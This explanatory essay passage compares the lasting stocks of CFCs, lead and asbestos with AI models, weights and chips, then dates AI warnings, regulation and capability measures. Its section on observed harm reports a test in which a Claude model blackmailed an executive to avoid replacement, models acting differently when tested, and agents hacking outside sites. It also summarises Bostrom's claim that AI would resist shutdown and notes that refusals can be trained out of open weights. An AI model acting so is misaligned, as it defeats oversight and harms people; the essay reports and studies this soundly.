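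The stock *S* shrinks only if releases *E* are smaller than *S*/*τ*, where *τ* is the lifetime. A cut that leaves *E* above that amount slows the growth without stopping it. If releases stay constant, the stock eventually levels off at *Eτ*. If they stop, the stock decays exponentially. With a lifetime of 100 years, it loses about 10% in the first decade and takes 69 years to halve.

*A Pro-active Stratospheric Ozone Protection Scenario* (Ha-Duong, Mégie and Hauglustaine, 2003) puts CFC releases at about a million tonnes a year and the sustainable level at 200,000, figures that Mégie later repeated. If, as a simplification, all CFCs are treated as one gas with a lifetime of 100 years, the critical stock, above which the ozone hole forms, is 200,000 × 100, or 20 million tonnes. At a million tonnes a year, the stock would reach that level in 22 years and keep growing towards 100 million. Halving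 the releases, as governments agreed to do in 1987, would only have lowered the final stock to 50 million.

The equation also gives a price for delay. When the stock reaches the critical level, people are adding a million tonnes a year and nature is removing 200,000, so the stock grows by 800,000 tonnes a year. Once releases stop, it shrinks by only about 200,000. Undoing one year of delay therefore takes about four years:

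| Years of further releases after the critical level | Stock at the end (million tonnes) | Years to fall back if releases stop | Total years above the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 23.9 | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 32 | 42 |
| 20 | 34.5 | 55 | 75 |

### What an earlier phase-out would have done

Ha-Duong and colleagues simulated a phase-out of CFCs ten years earlier than the real one. In their model, the earlier phase-out prevented the ozone hole at moderate cost. They concluded that ten years without a decision had caused fifty years of imbalance.

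The simple equation gives a similar answer. A ten-year delay leads to 42 years above the critical level if releases stop all at once, and 51 years if 50,000 tonnes a year continue to leak. The close match is partly luck, because real CFCs have different lifetimes and real releases did not stay constant.

The finding about cost is harder to check because the treaty created the market for many CFC substitutes. A model can estimate the price of a substitute, but it cannot show that firms would have found one as quickly under an earlier, more disputed rule. The physical result is more certain because it follows from the long lifetimes of CFCs.

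Ha-Duong and colleagues also allowed about ten years between the production of CFCs and their effect on ozone. Part of that time is the slow rise of the gas to the stratosphere. The rest comes from a second stock, which specialists call a bank: the gas still sealed inside refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. If *P* is yearly production, *B* the bank and *θ* (theta) the average time the gas stays in equipment, then

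d*B*/d*t* = *P* − *B*/*θ*, with *E* = *B*/*θ*.

A ban on production sets production (*P*) to zero, but emissions (*E*) continue until the bank is empty. The atmospheric record fits this. Emissions began to fall sharply in the late 1980s, but chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere did not start to decline until around 2000.

The inequality for acting in time therefore needs another term, *M*, the number of years for which harm keeps growing after action. It becomes *W* + *L* + *M* < *D*. For ozone, *M* was about 13 years, as long as the lead time.

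### Where the ozone layer stands in 2026

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) updates the trends behind these dates. Its executive summary is out, and the full report will follow at the end of the year.

In the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), a NOAA scientist estimated that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way from their peak to their level before the ozone hole. That decline took 25 years, and at the same pace the remaining two thirds would take another 50.

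The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to reveal much about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. The 2026 hole covered 25 million square kilometres on average during the peak season, a third more than the year before, and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica in winter and allows clouds to form that help chlorine destroy ozone. The same weather would have produced an even larger hole if the air had held as much chlorine as it did in 2000.

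Continuing releases are a better reason for concern. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals such as plastics and nonstick coatings. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5% would escape, since companies lose money when feedstock leaks. But Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical leak at 3.6%. Feedstock use, which was expected to decline after 2000, had instead risen by 163% by 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

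If leaks continue at the current 3.6%, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes recovers about seven years late, with a range of six to eleven. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) gives recovery dates of 2065 with no leaks, 2066 with leaks of 0.5% and 2073 at the current rate. At the current rate, total emissions stop falling around 2045, so *E* never gets close to zero. The 2022 assessment had estimated that ending feedstock emissions would bring recovery forward by almost four years, but the new dates imply eight.

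The 2073 date applies to the middle latitudes, although *Repair delayed* sets it beside the 2066 forecast for Antarctica. The 2022 assessment expected ozone in the middle latitudes to recover by about 2040. The 2073 and 2040 dates probably differ because they measure different things. One common definition of recovery is the year when ozone-depleting gases return to their 1980 levels. Ozone itself can recover sooner, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which increases ozone there. By the gas-based definition, the expected date has slipped by 17 years since 2006, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Its title names two causes, feedstocks and old equipment (the bank).

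Even this treaty, which is easy to tighten, has not yet dealt with the leaks. IISD reports that its members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025. A year later in Kigali, they discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have few but could not agree on how to run them, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, so the remaining problem is small compared with the one governments solved.

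### Lead in soil and asbestos in lungs

Lead is an element, so it does not break down. In soil beside old roads, *τ* is so long that the stock hardly shrinks unless someone digs it up or covers it. The body clears lead from blood within months, so American children's blood lead fell quickly as lead was phased out of gasoline. But the lead already in city soil stayed there, and later children swallowed it with the dust.

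Asbestos can cause illness decades after a ban because the cancers can take 20 to 40 years to appear. Someone who breathed the dust in 1999, when Britain banned asbestos, could fall ill as late as 2039.

### What people can withdraw in AI

AI models leave no residue in the air, but some of what developers release is just as hard to take back. It helps to go through the parts separately:

| What exists | Can anyone withdraw it? | What limits the remaining danger |
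|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which runs only on its developer's computers | Yes, within minutes, unless someone has stolen a copy | The developer's ability to monitor and refuse users |
| Downloaded weights, the trained parameters of an open-weight model | No | The cost of running the model, and better defences |
| Published methods | No | The computing power and skill needed to use them |
| Chips already built | Partly, by seizure or by limits on their use | Wear and obsolescence |
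| Dependence on deployed systems | Yes, at a cost that grows with use | Working alternatives |

Almost no harm from a hosted model continues after action, because its developer can switch it off, much as OpenAI paused its own training runs in 2026. But if a hacker or a dishonest employee copies the weights, whoever has the copy can run it like an open model, and the developer can't switch that copy off.

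Downloaded weights are at the other extreme. The developer can delete the original file, and a government can order websites to remove it, but neither can reach the copies on private machines. The developer also cannot add safeguards to those copies later, and anyone who has the weights can often stop the model from refusing dangerous requests with a small amount of further training. In the inequality above, *M* then has no upper limit, and any restriction on the model itself has to come before its release.

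Published methods outlast any particular model, because no government can make scientists forget what they have read. Leo Szilárd tried to keep fission research out of the journals for this reason.

Of the five, chips come closest to a pollutant that decays, because they wear out, unlike files. Companies commonly expect AI servers to last around five or six years. With *τ* = 5, ending all sales would halve the stock in about three and a half years. The actual decline would be slower, because owners who could not buy new chips would keep their old ones running.

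Dependence on an AI system resembles dependence on refrigerators that contain CFCs. Nobody proposed shutting down the world's cold stores in 1987, so the treaty limited new CFC production and let old equipment run. A hospital or bank that has rebuilt its work around an AI system is in the same position. The developer could withdraw the system tomorrow, but the customer might no longer have the staff to do the work without it. This is the problem Collingridge described, and withdrawal gets harder with each year of use.

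### The adaptation buffer

If some releases cannot be undone, the useful time to act is before they happen. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this time an *adaptation buffer* in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner*, the host introduces the idea by pointing out that the first demonstration of a capability is typically expensive.

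Toner thinks it is unrealistic for governments to keep AI that is good at programming and science out of most people's hands, as they try to do with nuclear weapons, and that using the buffer well would also be less authoritarian. Many people who work on AI safety favor such restrictions because this AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, and some people would like to do so. But as the computing power needed for a given capability falls, a government that wants to stop its spread has to watch more and more people, which is why restriction raises worries about authoritarianism.

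Pilz, Heim and Brown explain the economics behind the buffer in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. More people can then afford to reach that level (the *access effect*), and everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). The developers with the most computing power therefore tend to discover a new capability first and stay ahead while it spreads. They can warn everyone else if they test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find.

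The two positions differ less than Toner's title suggests. Pilz, Heim and Brown also want governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous capabilities are widely available, but they allow for slowing the spread of particularly dangerous ones, which lengthens the buffer. Whether the extra time justifies the drawbacks of slowing the spread depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. A software company can write a patch in days, although its customers may take months to install it. Stocks of protective equipment against a new disease take years to build, so a few extra months would not be enough.

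### How long the buffer is now

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives one estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how long ago the best publicly available closed models had performed as well as the best current open ones. On 3 December 2026, the lag was about three months for the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about six months for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The two estimates use different tests, so they do not prove that hacking skills spread more slowly than others.

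Three months may be an underestimate. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. Raschka also counts from the day a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has usually had it for some time. Those earlier weeks or months add to the buffer only if the developer tells the people who have to prepare.

A capability that anyone can download may still be too expensive for most people to use, so price is a second barrier. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a harmful task costs *C* when AI first becomes able to do it, and an attacker can spend *b*, the wait in years is

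*T* = ln(*C*/*b*) / ln 13.

An attacker who wants to avoid a developer's monitoring needs both an open model and enough money, so the buffer is roughly the longer of the two waits:

| First price compared with the attacker's budget | Wait for the price to fall | Wait for an open-weight model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 3–7 months | 3–7 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 3–7 months | 11 months |
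| 100 times | 22 months | 3–7 months | 22 months |
| 1,000 times | 32 months | 3–7 months | 32 months |

The buffer is therefore a few months against a government or a rich criminal gang, but it may be two years or more against a lone attacker with little money if the capability is expensive at first.

These figures are rough, and the longer ones are the least reliable. The price in Epoch's example fell much faster than Epoch's average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. At that rate, the 22 months in the table would shrink to about 12. Answering test questions is also much simpler than carrying out a long attack, and nobody has shown that the price of such an attack falls as steadily.

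A buffer of three to seven months is shorter than almost any response in the historical cases. Even the conventions after Chernobyl took five months, and the gene-splicing guidelines took three years. A legislature that begins work when a capability first appears will nearly always finish after it has spread. The buffer is long enough for measures prepared beforehand, such as giving defenders early access to a model so they can look for flaws in their own software.

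### Where the comparison with a pollutant fails

Each tonne of CFCs did about as much damage as the one before it, so a treaty that cut releases by half reduced the damage. But most of the effect of publishing an AI model's weights comes from the first public copy. Asking developers to release half as many open-weight models would do little if those still released included the most capable ones.

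A released model can also become harmless while copies of it still exist, unlike a CFC molecule, which stays harmful for as long as it is in the air. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to write fake news and spam, then released it that November. The weights are still on the internet, but few people worry about them now, partly because the fears were exaggerated and partly because much better models have replaced it. An old model also becomes less dangerous when companies fix the flaws it could exploit. So AI has a kind of *τ*, but its length depends on what defenders do. It may be very long for knowledge of how to make a weapon against which there is no good defence.

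Open models also bring benefits, including to defenders. A hospital's security staff can use the same downloaded model as the people trying to break in. CFCs, by contrast, were useful in refrigerators but had no benefit once they reached the stratosphere. This difference is a fair objection to treating every open release as pollution, and it makes the net effect of a release much harder to calculate than the effect of a tonne of gas.

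The adaptation buffer measures the time before many people can misuse a capability, so it is little help when the danger comes from the first developer's own model. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and no outsider had to download anything. The buffer may be zero for loss of control over a frontier model, and any protection has to be in place before the developer starts the training run.

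## Dating the warnings and the actions on AI

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would one day take control from people. The European Union's first legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. The delay between warning and action was 74 years if measured from Turing's prediction, but less than two years if measured from November 2023, when governments first jointly acknowledged a danger of this kind.

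### Turing, Wiener, Good and Bostrom

Alan Turing was as well qualified as anyone alive to warn about AI. In 1951 he told an audience in Manchester that machines able to learn would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He barely explained how this would happen. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which was too vague for any government to plan around.

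Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* in May 1960 that a machine may pursue its goal so fast that people cannot stop it before the damage is done. He wrote that people should therefore be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener was partly thinking of a program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, at checkers. Samuel published a reply that September, arguing that machines have no will and do only what people have instructed them to do.

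In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's warning is mostly in that condition. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before 2000.

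Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book-length warning. It argues that a highly capable AI system would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final goal. Such a system might also behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. These claims are specific enough for researchers to look for the behaviour. Bostrom is a philosopher, but the book drew on decades of technical work, including Good's.

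Wiener has the best claim to the first plausible warning, because he named a cause, a harm and a mechanism. But 2014 is a more useful start date, because in 1960 nobody knew how to build the machines he had in mind and there was no product to restrict. The decades after 1960 therefore measure how long the technology took to arrive more than how slowly governments moved. CFCs, by contrast, were already in the air in 1974, and a government could have banned spray cans the next day. By 2014 there was an industry for governments to watch, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind that January.

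### From scepticism in 2009 to confirmation in 2025

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, considered warnings of an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. It reported overall scepticism about both but recommended more research.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures show that some of the field's leaders took the risk seriously. But nobody had reviewed the evidence for the signers, and the statement didn't explain how AI could cause extinction or how likely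 that was. Other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, rejected the idea that AI posed such a risk.

The Bletchley Declaration followed in November 2023. In it, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The risks they named included misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The declaration was official, but it was a diplomatic text rather than a scientific finding.

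The International AI Safety Reports come closest to the definition of a confirmed warning, since they review research with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues separate risks that have already caused documented harm from more uncertain but potentially severe ones, such as loss of control. The experts gave only technical advice, and the report does not recommend policies.

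The reports confirm that the hazard deserves serious attention, not that the disaster will happen. That standard is fair because the US National Academy of Sciences claimed no more in 1976, when it called the CFC hypothesis credible. The confirmed warning on AI dates from 2025 on a strict reading and 2023 on a lenient one.

### Whether the harm has occurred

Researchers have measured some of the behaviour Bostrom described, mostly in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In 96% of runs, one of its own models, Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal an executive's affair after learning that the executive planned to replace it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office. Tests can also make models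 look safer than they are, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Some misbehaviour has since occurred outside tests. The attack in July 2026 affected a company other than OpenAI, Hugging Face. In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. At the end of that month, the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported for the same site in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

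Other harms attributed to AI have already led to lawsuits. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Two years later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and assisted suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These are allegations, and they concern a different hazard from the one Turing and Bostrom wrote about.

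Legislators have dealt with such visible harms fairly quickly. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a year after the Florida lawsuit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, became law on 19 May 2025. It was the only enacted law in a tracker of federal AI legislation that the law firm Steptoe (2025) updated that December. Journalists first reported on AI-made pornography of real people in December 2017, so the lead time was about seven and a half years.

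Wiener's warning could count as fulfilled. On 6 May 2010, exactly fifty years after his article appeared, an automated program sold American share futures without regard to price and helped set off a crash that lasted minutes. Regulators approved automatic trading halts for individual shares five weeks later. But the catastrophe that people signed statements about in 2023, in which AI kills very large numbers of people or permanently escapes control, has not happened, so there is no date of observed harm for that hazard. If the Hugging Face attack counts as a small first instance, the EU's duties came a year before it.

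### The European Union's law

The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the act the first legal framework on AI. It bans a few uses of AI and places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the member governments added one before the law's publication in July 2024.

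That chapter is the part closest to the warnings. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply includes loss of control among those risks. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement began a year later.

On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies exactly what they have to do to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first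 standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The Commission has not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models.

### American states, orders and bills

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits what a model may be able to do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under both laws a "catastrophic risk" must involve harm from a single incident, and that a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or loss of property. An exception covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls or monitoring.

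States have kept passing such laws even though the Trump administration sees burdensome regulation as an obstacle in a race with China, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. At the federal level, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report on their testing of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

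On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) complained that the order outlined a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

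Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could still compel a company by using export controls, an existing power, to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. They lasted 18 days and applied only to Anthropic, but other developers now have good reason to treat the voluntary system as compulsory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system de facto licensing. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

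The September accord is voluntary too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it without agreeing on any dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an outside safety auditor and set up an internal monitoring team by the end of the month, and have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

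Congress has produced many AI bills but has not passed a law on frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Hugging Face attack sped up the drafting. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) dates the AI Kill Switch bill to within days of it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that on 9 September OpenAI urged members of Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". The CFC industry made a similar shift toward supporting regulation in September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, though OpenAI has not said it would accept whatever law Congress writes.

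*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, independent organisations would do the testing.

- **The FRONTIER Act** prescribes least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
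- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. Bills expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills will have to reintroduce them.

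### China, Britain and the lack of a treaty

China regulated earlier than the EU. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow rules on content and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment. The rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say. In November 2026 the country's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), but the plan has no text yet.

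The same is true of the Manchester Compact, an agreement on human control of AI that Britain hopes to negotiate during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office announced it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Council of Europe does have an AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy and lets each government decide how to apply it to private companies.

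| Action | Position in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; last duties due in August 2028 | Anyone who supplies or uses AI in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, mainly the largest |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force; wider legislation planned | Companies serving the Chinese public |
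| US order of June 2026 | In force | Federal agencies, and developers who volunteer |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Lifted after 18 days | Anthropic, while they lasted |
| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December | Nobody, in law |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Nobody yet |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Nobody yet |

The best date for a first restriction is August 2025, when the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. Biden's order came earlier but, like New York City's ban on leaded gasoline, did not last. The EU's rules apply to American and Chinese developers who sell there, but a developer can avoid them by staying out of the European market, so they do not amount to a binding agreement covering most producers. CFC producers in member countries could not avoid the Montreal Protocol this way. No law in force stops developers from building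 ever more capable models before they know how to control them, so AI still has no adequate limit and counts as a censored case.

### The elapsed years

The table subtracts calendar years. A plus sign marks a minimum as of 2026.

| Start | EU AI Act adopted, 2024 | First restriction, 2025 | California's law in force, 2026 | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 75+ |
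| Wiener, 1960 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 66+ |
| Good, 1965 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 61+ |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12+ |
| Extinction statement and Bletchley, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3+ |
| First full International AI Safety Report, 2025 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1+ |

The first restriction on CFCs came four years after the first warning. For AI, the gap is 74 years counting from Turing's warning and 60 counting from I. J. Good's, and either would make the response slower than the one to leaded gasoline. Counting from 2023, the gap is two years, half that for CFCs.

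But counting from 2023 compares AI's confirmed warning with ozone's plausible one. Governments took 11 years to act after the plausible warning about AI and four after the one about CFCs, but two years after the confirmed warning in both cases. They have been about as quick on AI as they were on ozone once an official body took the danger seriously, and much slower before that. The AI measures are also weaker. The American spray ban removed a large share of the pollutant, whereas the EU's rules mainly require developers to assess risks and reduce them as they judge best.

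A binding agreement in 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency, would come thirteen years after Bostrom's book, the same delay as with ozone. The current state of the talks gives no reason to expect one.

### AI compared with data protection

One study suggests that institutions now act faster. Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Accountability in AI* that AI was moving from ethical principles to proposed regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued principles on data protection in 1980, and the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The OECD issued principles on AI in 2019, and the EU proposed regulation in April 2021.

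Those dates give intervals of 15 years and two years, a factor of more than seven. Percy and colleagues chose a more cautious factor of two, apparently because the OECD may have acted late on data protection and early on AI. They also mention British principles for robotics from 2011, which would reduce the factor to 1.5. They do not show how they arrived at a factor of two.

The comparison also pairs a finished law with a mere proposal. The Commission had proposed the data directive in 1990. Matching each stage with its counterpart gives a more useful result:

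| Stage | Data protection: years after OECD principles | AI: years after OECD principles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 10 (1990) | 2 (2021) | 5 |
| Adoption | 15 (1995) | 5 (2024) | 3 |
| Full application | 18 (1998) | 9 (2028, planned) | 2 |

"Twice as fast" is therefore right for the whole process, if the EU keeps to its new dates. The EU saved nearly all of that time before the proposal, by starting earlier on AI, and then legislated at its usual speed. From proposal to full application, the data directive took eight years, the General Data Protection Regulation that replaced it took six, and the AI Act will take seven.

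Even the early gain is doubtful, because data protection began before the OECD's 1980 principles. Sweden had a national law by 1973, and the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty for signature in 1981.

### The view that rules have come too early

Percy and colleagues, three of whom worked for the gambling-software company Playtech, saw the fast pace of regulation as a sign that it might be ineffective and that governments might neglect the alternatives. They cite claims that early rules held back the car industry and that pollution rules favoured large firms that could afford to comply. Weak early rules can also give a false sense of security. But Percy and colleagues add that regulation can come too late, as it did for the radioactive drinks that companies once sold as tonics, and that people may never know whether a particular rule was early or late.

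Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act more directly, arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus changed little except the dates. The missing standards support part of this complaint, because legislators wrote duties before anyone had worked out how a company could show it had met them.

The strongest evidence for the critics is the Commission's 2021 proposal. It sorted AI by intended use, but ChatGPT, released nineteen months later, had no particular intended use. A law adopted quickly in 2021 would have missed the models that now cause most concern. Yet the early start also helped. Because a bill was already before the European Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add a chapter to it instead of starting again. The United States had no such bill, and four years later it still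 has no federal law on frontier models.

A premature rule does less harm if a government can easily correct it. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. The Commission proposed amendments to it in the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the EU adopted them six months later, before the Act's high-risk duties had applied to anyone.

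## Measuring the pace of AI progress against the pace of institutions

The EU took 39 months to turn its 2021 proposal on AI into law. Nobody can measure AI progress over those months as exactly, because it has no agreed unit. Researchers mostly track the length of the tasks that models can complete, their scores on standard tests called benchmarks, and the computing power of the chips they run on. Each measure leaves out something that matters when comparing AI progress with the pace of institutions.

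### Time horizons

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs rather than the time the model takes. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

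METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.

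If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *t* the length of a task, the chance of success *p* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours.

The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently they have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a mistake. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

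METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, because too few of them are long enough. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Developers have released stronger models since May, so 16 hours is a lower bound.

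METR rejects the claim that its chart shows AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people share it as evidence of this. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. The contractors whose times set the task lengths also knew nothing about the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. An experienced employee might need much less.

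A model also fails at some tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

### Benchmark scores and computing power

Benchmark scores can rise much faster than time horizons. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

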